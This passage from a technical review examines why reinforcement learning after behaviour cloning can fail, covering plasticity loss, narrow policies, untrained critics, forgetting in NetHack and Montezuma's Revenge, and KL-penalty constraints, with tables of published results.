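Agents with larger weights and more dead units tended to lose more plasticity. Gradient size alone did not correlate significantly with plasticity loss. The most reliable remedies kept the weights small or close to their starting values, and a gentle version of shrink-and-perturb combined with layer normalisation (which rescales the signals inside the network) worked best overall. Resetting only the last layer failed in all three kinds of change that Juliani and Ash tested. A new last layer should make the policy's choices much more random, so this failure suggests the problem lay deeper in the network. Juliani and Ash also used an entropy bonus throughout training, although a bonus doesn't guarantee high entropy.

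For robots with continuous motions, narrowness may account for much more of the problem. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, studied PPO with a bell-curve policy whose width σ is a separate number outside the network. If the network outputs the mean μ, the derivative of log π(a | s) with respect to μ is

(a − μ) / σ²

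A typical sampled motion lies about σ from the mean, so the gradient is about 1/σ in size. The second derivative, which measures curvature, is −1/σ². If σ falls from 1 to 0.1, the gradients grow about tenfold and the curvature a hundredfold, so a previously safe step can overshoot. Grieco and colleagues prove a version of this for PPO's clipped objective under some technical conditions. Large gradients and sharp curvature, which researchers often take as signs of lost plasticity, can therefore come from a narrow policy alone.

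They tested the idea on a simulated four-legged robot whose floor changed friction every two million steps. Ordinary PPO eventually collapsed. Penalising large weights and changing Adam's settings together prevented the collapse but also kept σ larger. When Grieco and colleagues gave ordinary PPO the same σ schedule without the weight penalty, it did about as well.

In another test, they trained a robot arm to reach targets, locked one of its joints and continued training. Resetting only σ to its original value at that point let the arm relearn the task within about 100 iterations. All three entropy bonus settings they tried, including zero, did worse, and the difference carried over to a real arm. The policy was therefore narrow but easy to retrain. This doesn't conflict with the maze results, because those agents chose between discrete moves and had no separate σ to reset. None of the policies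 in either study started from behaviour cloning.

### Cloning before GAIL

An experiment that did start from cloning used generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which uses no reward from the task itself. Instead, a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the demonstrator's actions from the policy's, and the policy is rewarded for actions that the discriminator classifies as the demonstrator's. In a common version the reward is −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the action came from the demonstrator. An action with D = 0.5 gets a reward of 0.69, and one with D = 0.9 gets 2.3. A reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO then uses this reward to improve the policy.

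Jena, Liu and Sycara (2020), in *Augmenting GAIL with BC for sample efficient imitation learning*, compared GAIL from scratch with GAIL from a cloned policy on five simulated robots. The scores are averages over three random seeds:

| Task | Clone alone | GAIL from scratch | GAIL from the clone | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,967 | 2,733 | 1,238 | −327 |
| HalfCheetah | −389 | 4,547 | 3,808 | −923 |
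| Hopper | 1,776 | 3,036 | 14 | 15 |
| Reacher | −86.7 | −9.8 | −9.8 | −136.7 |
| Walker2d | 789 | 6,718 | 712 | −3 |

Starting from the clone was worse than starting from scratch on four tasks and made no difference on Reacher. The HalfCheetah gap is smaller than the spread of the scores, but the Hopper and Walker2d gaps are very large. In a car-racing game played from images, GAIL scored higher from the clone (595) than from scratch (420), but the clone alone scored 695.

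Jena and colleagues suggest the warm-start effect as a likely cause, noting that the clone had trained on only 70% of the demonstrations. The effect seems too weak to explain the Hopper result. Warm starts lowered the image classifiers' accuracy by a few percentage points, whereas the Hopper policy fell from the clone's performance to that of a random policy.

Other studies attribute the problem to the networks that guide the policy. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 agents with different settings and found that cloning first gave a very small gain in most environments. The policy usually got worse at the start, which they attribute to updates from a randomly initialised critic and discriminator. To test the discriminator's role, Yue, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *OLLIE*, collected more than 100 rollouts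 from each pretrained policy and trained the discriminator on them before the policy began to change. This remedied the early decline, which suggests that the policy network hadn't simply lost its capacity to learn.

*Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. Its bound on the gap between the demonstrator and the final policy includes one term for the error in the initial policy and another for the error in the initial reward. Cloning shrinks only the policy term. The proof uses tables instead of neural networks, so it doesn't involve loss of plasticity. The bound explains why cloning might help very little, but not why it would leave a policy worse off than a random start.

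The discriminator can't fully explain the table either, because Jena and colleagues also trained theirs on the clone's behaviour beforehand. The critic may still be a cause, especially since it shared most of its layers with the policy.

This makes the GAIL result weak evidence about PPO with an ordinary reward. In GAIL, the reward changes as the discriminator learns, and a poor discriminator can reward the clone for abandoning good behaviour. The sensor that detects a seated plug applies the same reward rule throughout training. However, PPO after cloning also starts with an untrained critic, as GAIL does, and this can make a policy forget its skill without any loss of plasticity.

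### A language model after 32 epochs of imitation

In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence, although they used GRPO rather than PPO. They fine-tuned EvoLM-4B, a small language model, on 100,000 maths solutions and compared the checkpoints after 2 and 32 epochs. They made the test deliberately extreme by keeping the learning rate constant and using no weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero), so that long training would have its full effect.

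After 2 epochs, the model's entropy was 0.184 and it solved 15.2% of the problems in MATH-500, a maths benchmark. After 32 epochs, its entropy was 0.024 and it solved 15.8%. With several attempts per problem, the 2-epoch model did better, solving 30.5% compared with 27.0% for the 32-epoch model. The longer training had also moved the weights much further from the base model, with extreme changes in a few of them.

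During GRPO, the 32-epoch model had much larger gradients than the 2-epoch model, but its weights changed less. Liu and colleagues used a version of Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size, and they also scaled down any overall gradient with a norm above 1. Both steps reduce the effect of gradient size, so how far a weight moves depends mostly on whether successive gradients have the same sign. Gradients of +1, +1, +1 and +1 move it four steps in one direction, while +10, −10, +10 and −10 leave it roughly where it began. The 32-epoch model's gradients may have been large but inconsistent in direction, which would fit the sharp curvature that Liu and colleagues describe.

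The average gradient should be small when a softmax policy is nearly deterministic, so large gradients suggest that something besides the output probabilities had changed. This evidence is not conclusive, because GRPO rescales the advantages in each group and single-batch gradients are very noisy.

### Averaging with the base model and resetting neurons

Liu and colleagues then repaired the 32-epoch model before GRPO, using a method they call Rejuvenation. It begins by averaging every weight with its value in the base model:

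new weight = α × (weight after SFT) + (1 − α) × (base weight)

With α = 0.5, the value used, a weight that SFT moved from 0.10 to 0.50 goes back to 0.30. This resembles shrink-and-perturb, except that the weights shrink towards the base model instead of zero.

The next step resets selected neurons completely to their base-model weights. Liu and colleagues run the base model and the 32-epoch model on the same solutions and find the tokens where the two models' entropies differ most, many of which are logical connectives. They then estimate how much each neuron contributes to the 32-epoch model's score for the recorded token, and reset the top 1% of contributors for each token. The whole repair takes about three minutes on one GPU.

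The table shows average scores before and after GRPO on five maths benchmarks and on three multiple-choice benchmarks unrelated to the training data:

| Starting point | Maths | Multiple choice | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 epochs | 10.8 → 20.0 | 7.4 → 14.1 | 9.1 → 17.0 |
| 32 epochs | 11.8 → 17.5 | 8.3 → 12.2 | 10.0 → 14.9 |
| 32 epochs, repaired | 8.1 → 19.7 | 2.8 → 15.3 | 5.4 → 17.5 |

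GRPO raised the 32-epoch model's score by 4.9 points, the 2-epoch model's by 7.9 and the repaired model's by 12.1. The last gain overstates the benefit of the repair, which had nearly halved the model's score before GRPO began. The final scores are a fairer comparison. The repair added 2.6 points to the 32-epoch model's final average and brought its maths score almost level with the 2-epoch model's.

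The repaired model's overall lead over the 2-epoch model comes entirely from the multiple-choice benchmarks, where the scores are hard to interpret. After GRPO, the repaired model got 26.2% on ARC-Challenge and 12.9% on GPQA-Diamond. Guessing would get about 25% on both, since their questions normally have four options. Part of the improvement is probably that the model learned to answer in a form the grader accepts.

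Averaging alone raised the final average score from 14.9 to 17.0, which was most of the improvement. Also resetting 1% of neurons raised it to 17.5, but resetting 0.5% instead gave 16.7, so the extra half point may be noise. The repair also raised the 2-epoch model's final average from 17.0 to 17.6 but lowered its maths score from 20.0 to 18.9.

For tasks that require using tools, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on customer-service conversations from τ-bench, again with SFT followed by GRPO. These are the final scores:

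| Starting point | Retail | Airline | Three multiple-choice benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate SFT | 78.3 | 16.1 | 60.3 |
| Long SFT | 70.3 | 19.9 | 59.9 |
| Long SFT, repaired | 77.0 | 17.5 | 60.5 |

On the retail τ-bench tasks, which the model trained on, the repair recovered most but not all of the lost performance. On the airline tasks, long SFT without the repair did best, and the repair lowered the score. The paper overstates the result when it describes the repair as bringing both scores back to the level of moderate SFT or beyond.

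### Separating plasticity from entropy

The repair works reasonably well in maths and on the retail tasks, but that doesn't show that lost plasticity was the problem. Resetting the neurons also raised the entropy of the tokens where the 32-epoch model had been overconfident, so GRPO had more varied answers to compare. Averaging restored some of the base model's behaviour as well as its weights. In the maths runs, the repaired model also had a different reference policy, because each run used its own starting model for the KL penalty, though the penalty was very weak.

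A better experiment would change the entropy without changing the weights, and the weights without changing the entropy. To raise the 32-epoch model's entropy, one can divide its output scores by a constant temperature above 1, chosen to bring the entropy up to 0.184, and keep that temperature during reinforcement learning. To replace the weights, one can train a fresh copy of the base model to reproduce the 32-epoch model's probabilities on a large amount of new text, passing over the text only once. The copy would behave almost identically but wouldn't have gone through 32 epochs of repetition. The two explanations predict different gains from reinforcement learning:

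| Starting point | If low entropy is the cause | If lost plasticity is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2-epoch model | Large gain | Large gain |
| 32-epoch model | Small gain | Small gain |
| 32-epoch model at a higher temperature | Large gain | Small gain |
| Fresh copy of the 32-epoch model | Small gain | Large gain |

In the temperature test, a higher temperature also makes useless tokens more likely, so if the model still failed to improve, the extra randomness might be the cause. Checking that pass@k had risen along with the entropy would help, as would teaching all four models a new task by supervised training, which doesn't depend on exploration.

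The same experiment would be easier to interpret on a robot arm with PPO. The entropy of a Gaussian policy depends only on σ, so if cloning leaves σ fixed, a clone trained for 32 epochs has the same entropy as one trained for 2. If the two clones succeeded equally often before PPO but one improved much less, lower starting entropy couldn't be the reason. The clones might still differ in the motions they had learned, so this test would need a fresh copy of the longer-trained clone too.

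## The untrained critic and the early loss of cloned skill

A cloned policy can have good coverage and a healthy network and still get worse as soon as PPO begins. Cloning trains only the policy, called the actor when a critic learns alongside it, and PPO typically uses a randomly initialised critic from the first batch.

### How a bad critic misleads a good policy

Suppose the clone passes through two states, X and Y, from which its returns average 10 and 2. In the first batch, one rollout from X returns 8 and one from Y returns 3. The rollout from X went worse than usual and the one from Y went better. A critic that predicts the batch average, 5.5, in every state gets both of them backwards:

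| State | True value | Sampled return | Correct advantage | Advantage with a prediction of 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 8 | −2 | +2.5 |
| Y | 2 | 3 | +1 | −2.5 |

PPO now makes a poor action in X more likely and a good action in Y less likely.

With enough rollouts, these errors cancel out. Suppose the clone chooses equally often between two actions in X, one returning 12 and the other 8. For a softmax policy, a sample of the better action changes that action's score in proportion to half the sample's advantage, and a sample of the worse action changes the same score in proportion to minus half its advantage. With the correct critic, both samples raise the better action's score by 1. With the crude critic, a sample of the better action raises it by 3.25 and a sample of the worse one lowers it by 1.25. Half the samples therefore move the score in the wrong direction, though the average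 change is still 1.

A batch is finite, though, and PPO makes several passes over it, so some of this noise ends up in the policy. The resulting random changes do little harm to a randomly initialised policy, but most of them make a skilled clone worse.

PPO also uses the critic's predictions for later states, and errors in those predictions don't cancel. If a random critic predicts 4 before the plug touches the rim and 1 afterwards, the one-step advantage of touching the rim is −3 every time, so collecting more rollouts doesn't average the error out. Generalized advantage estimation reduces this error by mixing in actual rewards, but doesn't remove it.

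Explained variance measures how bad a critic is. With G for the return and V for the prediction, it is

1 − Var(G − V) / Var(G)

In the example above, the correct critic scores 0.64 and the one that always predicts 5.5 scores 0. A critic that predicts 1 for X and 4 for Y scores −1.56, worse than having no information about the states. *EVPO* (2026) also found negative scores early in PPO training of language-model agents on two puzzle games, Sokoban and FrozenLake. Using the batch average instead of the critic's predictions for the first 50 steps on Sokoban and the first 25 on FrozenLake gave better results than plain PPO. So even the crude critic in the table can be better than an untrained one.

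### Training the critic while the actor waits

The obvious remedy is to freeze the policy until the critic is usable. In *PIRLNav*, Ramrakhya, Batra and colleagues (2023) cloned the behaviour of people who steered a virtual robot through unfamiliar houses to find a named object. When they gave the cloned policy a randomly initialised critic and started PPO, its success rate immediately began to fall. It recovered as the critic improved, but ended only slightly above its starting level.

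The critic couldn't simply be fitted to the human demonstrations, because they contain only successes. With a reward of 1 for finding the object, it would learn to predict about 1 everywhere. A successful search by the cloned policy would then have an advantage of about 0 and a failed one about −1, so PPO could only make actions less likely.

Their procedure has these steps:

1. Freeze the actor, along with any layers it shares with the critic, and set the critic's last layer close to zero.
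2. Let the clone act, sampling from its probabilities as it will during PPO, and train only the critic on the results until its loss levels off. This took 8 million steps.
3. Over the next 4 million steps, raise the actor's learning rate from zero and lower the critic's until the two are equal.
4. Train both at that rate.

Both the waiting and the gradual handover helped, and together they brought the final success rate to 61.9%, compared with 53.6% for the unprotected start.

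Freezing the shared layers prevents a second kind of damage from the critic. When the critic's predictions are far off, its loss sends large gradients through every layer it uses. If the actor shares those layers, these gradients change its behaviour regardless of the advantages. *ADEPT* (2026), which trains a robot to insert parts, gives the actor and critic separate layers for this reason. It trains the critic alone for 20 epochs after cloning, with the actor's σ fixed at about 0.14 so that its motions stay close to the cloned ones. PPO then makes small updates, with a clip of 0.05 and an actor learning rate a hundred times lower than in the earlier pretraining.

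Sometimes a trained critic already exists. In *HuMBLE* (2026), a humanoid robot's policy copies a teacher trained with reinforcement learning, so the teacher's critic is also available. But that critic predicts the teacher's returns, which the copy may not match. *HuMBLE* therefore keeps the copied policy fixed for 5,000 iterations while the critic adapts to it, then starts updating the policy with PPO.

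Completely isolating the actor from an untrained critic isn't always best. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested whether a fresh critic should influence the actor during a warm-up lasting 0.5% of training. Letting it do so generally improved later learning, most clearly on the harder tasks. However, the method trains a Q-function rather than using PPO, and its critic became useful very quickly. The result is a reason to keep any isolation short, but not much evidence about how a random critic affects PPO.

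### The cost and benefit on 15 robot tasks

Kernbach and colleagues fitted the critic before PPO started. They let the clone act for a number of steps, added up the discounted rewards that followed each state, and trained the critic to predict those totals. This is close to freezing the actor inside PPO, except that the totals depend only on observed rewards, while PPO's usual critic targets also depend partly on the critic's own earlier predictions.

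On the six tasks where PPO reached the target score without pretraining, the paper reports that cloning the actor cut the number of steps by 69.0% on average and pretraining both networks cut it by 86.1%. Its individual results imply a reduction of about 73% for the actor alone, so the gap is slightly smaller than those averages suggest. Over all 15 tasks, PPO needed 30.9% fewer steps with both networks pretrained than with only the actor pretrained.

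The count includes the rollouts for the critic as well as the demonstration and PPO steps, but not the training of the demonstrators or the search for good hyperparameters. These are the totals for seven of the tasks, in thousands of steps:

| Task | Cloned actor, random critic | Actor frozen until the critic settles | Critic fitted to the clone's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | 190.6 | 68.6 | 56.1 |
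| Hopper | 87.0 | 89.0 | 30.9 |
| Ant | 191.0 | 157.0 | 98.7 |
| Reacher | 196.8 | 36.8 | 58.7 |
| Humanoid | 52.1 | 88.1 | 53.1 |
| HumanoidStandup | 66.0 | 91.0 | 68.6 |
| InvertedDoublePendulum | 10.9 | 12.4 | 11.9 |

The benefit was clearest on Walker2D. After 49,500 steps of rollouts to train the critic, PPO reached the target in 6,000 steps, compared with 190,000 when the critic was random. With the random critic, the score first dropped below the demonstrators' level, as it also did on Ant.

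Critic pretraining didn't help on the last three tasks in the table. PPO took the same number of steps with and without it, so the extra rollouts were wasted, though the loss was at most 9.2%. Kernbach and colleagues note that the two humanoid tasks have far more sensor readings than the others, which may make the critic harder to fit. That can't explain the double pendulum, but PPO needed only 500 steps there after cloning, so a better critic could save very few. Freezing the actor took many more steps on Humanoid, because the policy stayed unchanged for 45,600 steps while the critic trained.

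The critic may not account for all of the gain. The full method also freezes most of the actor's layers after cloning and trains only the final part, which still receives the raw sensor readings. This reduced the number of steps by 22.1% compared with the same method without it. Letting the critic's rollouts run past the normal time limit accounted for another 10.4%. If a simulator stops a walker at the time limit, the states just before the cutoff look nearly worthless, even though the walker could have kept going.

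### Starting the critic from a reward model

When a language model's reward comes from people's preferences, engineers first train a reward model, a network that scores finished answers. Copying its weights into the critic is another way to start the critic, and it seems sensible because both networks take text and produce a number.

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, found that an untrained critic can ruin PPO on long reasoning. Their 32-billion-parameter model had been trained to imitate a few dozen examples of reasoning in a set format. When PPO began, its answers became much shorter and its maths scores fell.

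They traced the problem to the critic's predictions for unfinished answers. A reward model learns to score complete answers, so it tends to give a low score to one that has barely started. A critic should instead predict the score the finished answer is likely to get.

Suppose an answer has ten tokens, none of which affects its chance of success, and the average reward is 0.5. Every true advantage is then zero. But if the critic's prediction starts at 0.1 and rises by 0.04 with each token, every token appears to improve the answer. Generalized advantage estimation also credits each token with the later increases, multiplying an increase k tokens ahead by λ^k. With λ = 0.95, the first token gets an advantage of 0.32 and the last gets 0.04. Yuan and colleagues argue that this bias towards early tokens shortened the answers. The grading rule scored only the final result and gave no bonus for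 short answers.

Their remedy is value pretraining. They freeze the starting policy, have it keep producing answers, and train the critic to predict the reward each answer received. The critic's loss falls quickly at first as its predictions move into the right range, then more slowly as, in their interpretation, it learns which tokens make success more likely. They save the critic once its training has settled and reuse it in later PPO runs.

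They also changed how the critic learns during PPO. With λ = 0.95, a reward at the end of an answer shrinks to 0.6% of its size a hundred tokens earlier, so early predictions are trained almost entirely on other predictions and a bias can persist. Setting λ to 1 for the critic avoids this, while the actor keeps 0.95 to limit noise. These are the scores on AIME problems:

| Training | Share of attempts correct |
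|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 5.6% |
| PPO with value pretraining | 29.4% |
| PPO with value pretraining and separate λ values | 41.9% |
| GRPO | 35.8% |

More critic pretraining wasn't clearly better. After 100 steps of PPO, models whose critics had 50, 100 and 150 steps of pretraining scored 20.6%, 30.1% and 25.1%. Yuan and colleagues suspect overfitting in the longest run, but its score with 32 attempts per problem matched that of the 100-step run, so the drop could be noise.

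*VAPO* (2025), also from ByteDance, tested a system with seven changes to PPO, one of which was value pretraining. Removing it cut the AIME 2024 score from 60 to 11, a larger drop than removing any of the other six caused. The pretraining had taken only 50 steps. The system started from a base model with no SFT, so the critic problem isn't limited to fine-tuned models. In both studies, the critic without value pretraining was initialized from a reward model, and neither study tested a randomly initialized critic.

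Zheng and colleagues had found that the critic's starting weights mattered much less. They trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model with PPO and started the critic either from the reward model or from the SFT model with a random output layer. Both versions converged to similar results. Pretraining the critic mainly made early training steadier, and they recommended it for that reason.

The difference in tasks probably explains much of the disagreement. Chat answers are usually far shorter than reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens, so the reward passes back through fewer tokens and the critic can correct itself sooner. Zheng and colleagues also used a KL penalty, which limits the damage while the critic is still inaccurate, whereas Yuan and colleagues used none. Zheng and colleagues compared reward and stability over fairly short runs, not final accuracy on a hard task. Their results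 show that PPO can recover from an imperfect critic under favourable conditions, which is not enough to justify ignoring the critic.

The starting critic may matter more when the reward is sparse. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026), a short period of value pretraining improved PPO's final results on an image generator. This test was chosen because its reward was relatively sparse. Yuan and colleagues also believe that the critic matters more when the starting policy is stronger, because it has more skill to lose. That is plausible, but none of their experiments varied the policy's strength.

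### Forgetting without a bad critic

Even a good critic doesn't protect skills that the policy doesn't get to use. Suppose a robot arm must open a drawer before it can plug in a cable, but has learned only to plug in the cable. Early rollouts all end at the closed drawer, so they contain no advantages for plugging in the cable. But the updates for the drawer change weights that the plugging skill also depends on. By the time the arm learns to open the drawer, it may no longer be able to insert the plug.

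Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) built a tiny version of this in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*. An agent must walk right to fetch an apple and then walk left to bring it home. It observes −c on the way out and c on the way back, and it steps right with probability σ(w × observation + b). They first trained the agent only on the walk back.

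If the agent learned to go left through b, say with w = 0 and b = −3, it goes left 95% of the time on both legs. Reinforcement learning then has to raise b so that the agent can reach the apple. At b = 3 the agent goes right 95% of the time, even on the way home, when it should go left. But if it learned through w, with w = −3, b = 0 and c = 1, it already goes in the correct direction on both legs, and reinforcement learning has nothing to undo. The experiments used REINFORCE, a simple policy gradient method that needs no critic. Forgetting was worse when c was small, which encouraged the agent to rely on b, and when the apple was further away.

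### What happened in NetHack

NetHack is a dungeon game with a new map in every run. Wołczyk and colleagues started from a network that had cloned 115 billion steps of play by AutoAscend, a hand-written bot, and trained it further with an asynchronous version of PPO. Before this further training, they trained only the critic's output layer for 500 million steps, so an untrained critic can't explain the results.

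They compared plain PPO with three ways of retaining the clone's skill. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the weights that mattered most to the clone's behaviour. Rehearsal keeps training the policy on recorded games. Kickstarting keeps the policy close to the clone in the states it currently visits. These are the average scores over 1,000 games per run:

| Policy | Score |
|---|---|
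| PPO from scratch | 776 |
| Clone before PPO | 5,218 |
| Clone, then plain PPO | 647 |
| Clone, then PPO with EWC | 3,976 |
| Clone, then PPO with rehearsal | 7,610 |
| Clone, then PPO with kickstarting | 10,588 |

Plain PPO destroyed nearly all of the clone's skill and finished below PPO from scratch. With kickstarting, the same starting policy doubled its score.

To test for forgetting directly, they had AutoAscend play until it reached a deeper part of the dungeon, saved the game there, and let each policy take over. On level 4, rehearsal and kickstarting both consistently improved performance. In Sokoban, a branch of the dungeon with box-pushing puzzles, plain PPO lost the clone's skill, and kickstarting had trouble preserving it because the policy rarely got that far in its own games. Rehearsal did better because it kept training the policy on recorded games that included the puzzles.

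The collapse to 647 probably had causes beyond the loss of skills in unvisited states. The clone rarely left the first level yet scored over 5,000, so plain PPO must also have damaged its play in states it visited often. Kickstarting's success supports this, because the method acts only on visited states. The critic might still have contributed, since pretraining changed only its last layer. A smaller difference between the runs was that those with a retention method had no entropy bonus.

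### Room 7 in Montezuma's Revenge

The evidence from Montezuma's Revenge fits the forgetting explanation more closely. In this Atari game, the player crosses a series of rooms with very few rewards. Wołczyk and colleagues first trained a policy only on the rooms from Room 7 onward, then used PPO to train it on the whole game from Room 1. They pretrained the policy with reinforcement learning instead of cloning, and both stages included a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states.

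While PPO trained on the early rooms, the policy was repeatedly placed in Room 7 to measure how often it got through or collected something. Its success rate there fell considerably, although the room had not changed. The rate began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent started reaching Room 7 by itself, but never returned to its original level. Rehearsal and EWC both kept the success rate roughly stable.

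Rehearsal also gave a higher final score than plain fine-tuning or training from scratch. EWC learned faster than plain fine-tuning but levelled off at a lower score, so preserving the old skill wasn't enough by itself. Kickstarting failed completely because it made the policy imitate the pretrained network in early rooms that the network had never seen. When Wołczyk and colleagues repeated the test with other starting rooms, rehearsal again produced better scores, though in one case, Room 14, it didn't prevent the initial drop.

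Task order also affects how much a policy forgets. In an experiment with a simulated robot arm and SAC, another actor-critic algorithm, a policy was trained on two tasks, which were then placed in a sequence of four. Plain fine-tuning forgot the familiar tasks when they came last, but when they came first it forgot nothing and did about as well as the retention methods. Adding more new tasks before the familiar ones made the loss worse. With one new task, the pretrained policy still learned one of the familiar tasks somewhat faster than a randomly initialised one did, but with four the advantage disappeared. Rehearsal preserved nearly all of this advantage in both cases, and even 100 stored examples were enough to keep good performance, although the skill dipped more at the beginning.

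Retaining old behaviour is harmful when that behaviour is poor. A method that stops the arm from forgetting how to insert a plug will also keep it approaching from the left, even when another approach would work better, unless the engineer can identify which states are worth protecting or gradually weakens the constraint during training.

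## Demonstrations as a starting point and as a constraint during reinforcement learning

Demonstrations can set the weights that reinforcement learning starts from, and they can keep pulling the policy back towards the demonstrated behaviour during training. Many pipelines use demonstrations both ways, but either can be used alone. In the NetHack experiments by Wołczyk and colleagues, plain PPO used the cloned weights only as a starting point, while kickstarting also pulled the policy back towards the cloned behaviour as it trained. An engineer could also start from random weights and add a cloning loss to every PPO update.

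When a policy gets stuck, the fix depends on whether the cause is the starting point or the constraint. Suppose the robot arm still brings the plug in from the left after a million steps of PPO. Its starting weights may keep it from ever trying the right, in which case it needs a wider initial policy. Or it may have tried the right often enough to learn that this works better, but a penalty for deviating from the cloned policy outweighs the gain. The penalty then needs to be weaker.

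### The best policy under a KL penalty

The usual pull is a KL penalty. Let ρ(a) be the probability that a frozen reference policy gives to action a (for a language model, a whole answer), r(a) the reward, and b the weight of the penalty. Training then maximises

Σ π(a) r(a) − b Σ π(a) log( π(a) / ρ(a) )

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence from the reference, which is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Since r(a) equals b log e^(r(a)/b), the two sums combine into

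−b Σ π(a) log( π(a) / (ρ(a) e^(r(a)/b)) )

The terms ρ(a) e^(r(a)/b) don't add up to 1, but dividing them by their total, Z, turns them into a policy:

π*(a) = ρ(a) e^(r(a)/b) / Z

The objective is now b log Z minus b times the KL divergence between π and π*. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is smallest when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof line by line, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference policy as a prior and the reward as evidence that updates it.

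Take an action that the reference chooses 0.1% of the time and whose reward is 1 higher than that of every other action. The formula multiplies its odds by e^(1/b):

| Penalty weight b | Odds multiplied by | Best probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 96% |
| 0.15 | 786 | 44% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.7% |

A modest change in b can therefore determine whether the policy adopts a rare behaviour or almost never uses it. If the reference gives an action zero probability, the policy does too, for every value of b (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

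The reward gap divided by b determines how much the odds change. The arm succeeds 70% of the time from the left and 90% from the right, a gap of only 0.2. With b = 0.1, the odds of approaching from the right are multiplied by e², which raises the probability from 0.1% to 0.7%. More practice can't raise it further, because 0.7% is the optimum for that value of b. Reaching 96% would require b = 0.02.

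PPO may not reach the optimum. If training starts from the reference policy, the gradient of the penalty is zero at first, so a rare action begins with the same tiny gradient as it would without a penalty. With unlimited samples and a network flexible enough to represent π*, training would raise the action's probability to the 96% in the table. After a realistic amount of training, the probability could still be close to 0.1%.

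Some methods swap the two policies in the divergence and penalise b Σ ρ(a) log( ρ(a) / π(a) ). Only −b Σ ρ(a) log π(a) depends on the policy in training, and that is a behaviour cloning loss with the reference as the demonstrator. It punishes the policy for neglecting what the reference does more than for trying something new. The optimum becomes

π(a) = b ρ(a) / (λ − r(a))

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With b = 0.5, the rare action in the example now has a best probability of about 50% instead of 0.7%. Even an action that the reference never takes can become common, provided that the policy in training sometimes samples it. Two pipelines with the same b can therefore have very different constraints.

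### Forms of the constraint

With language models, engineers usually subtract the penalty from the reward at each token. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the penalty as b(log π − log ρ), so it is 0.69b for a token whose probability has doubled. The reward for the answer itself normally comes only after the last token.

*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) describes a Minecraft agent that learned by cloning videos of human play and then trained with phasic policy gradient, a variant of PPO. Its KL loss uses the swapped order, with the frozen clone first, and replaces the usual entropy bonus. Where the agent has not yet learned to prefer one action over another, it does what people tend to do, which is far more likely to make progress than pressing random keys. In the team's tests, a high weight on this loss kept the agent from optimising the reward, and a low one failed to protect its skills.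 They settled on a weight that starts at 0.2 and is multiplied by 0.9995 each iteration, which halves it about every 1,400 iterations.

A KL penalty only compares the policies in states that the policy currently visits. Demonstration augmented policy gradient (DAPG), from *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (2017), trains on the demonstrated states as well. The task that best explains why is hammering a nail with a simulated 24-joint hand. A policy cloned from 25 demonstrations could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it near the nail. The recordings show how to hit the nail, but the policy can't make use of that until it has learned to hold the hammer properly, and by then ordinary fine-tuning has stopped looking at them. DAPG therefore follows the gradient

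Σ ∇log π(a | s) A(s, a) + Σ ∇log π(a | s) w

where the first sum runs over the policy's own rollouts and the second over the demonstrations. The second sum is a cloning gradient. Ideally its weight would be the advantage of each demonstrated action, but estimating that would require extra rollouts. DAPG uses a rule of thumb instead:

w = λ₀ λ₁ᵏ × (the largest advantage in the current batch)

with λ₀ = 0.1, λ₁ = 0.95 and k for the number of iterations so far. Tying w to the largest advantage keeps both sums on a similar scale. The factor λ₁ᵏ fades the demonstrations out, so that they don't hold back a policy that has become as good as the demonstrator.

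The hand reached 90% success in 30 to 55 iterations, depending on the task, by which time the factor λ₁ᵏ had fallen to between 21% and 6%. From random weights, it needed 146 to 880 iterations, even with a carefully designed reward that gave partial credit. That comparison changes the starting weights and also adds the cloning gradient, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. It also uses the natural policy gradient, not PPO. In *Dexterous Imitation Made Easy* (2022), reinforcement learning from a cloned start reached high success rates on every task with or without DAPG's extra term, which suggests that the start can be enough on some tasks. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets up a similar choice for PPO on a large robot model, between a KL loss towards the frozen clone and a cloning loss on the original recordings.

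OpenAI's InstructGPT combined two constraints. The paper on it, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), starts PPO from an SFT model and maximises

average of [ r − b log( π / π_SFT ) ] + c × average of log π(pretraining text)

The first average is over the model's answers to users' prompts, and π_SFT is the frozen SFT model. The second is the ordinary next-token objective, weighted by c, on text like that used to train the base model. The team added this second term because PPO had lowered the model's scores on public language benchmarks. Raising b a hundredfold did not restore those scores, but mixing in pretraining text did, with little effect on how much people liked the answers. A likely reason is that the KL penalty measures change only on the prompts used for PPO, and only relative to a model that had already been through SFT.

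### Changing the constraint but not the starting weights

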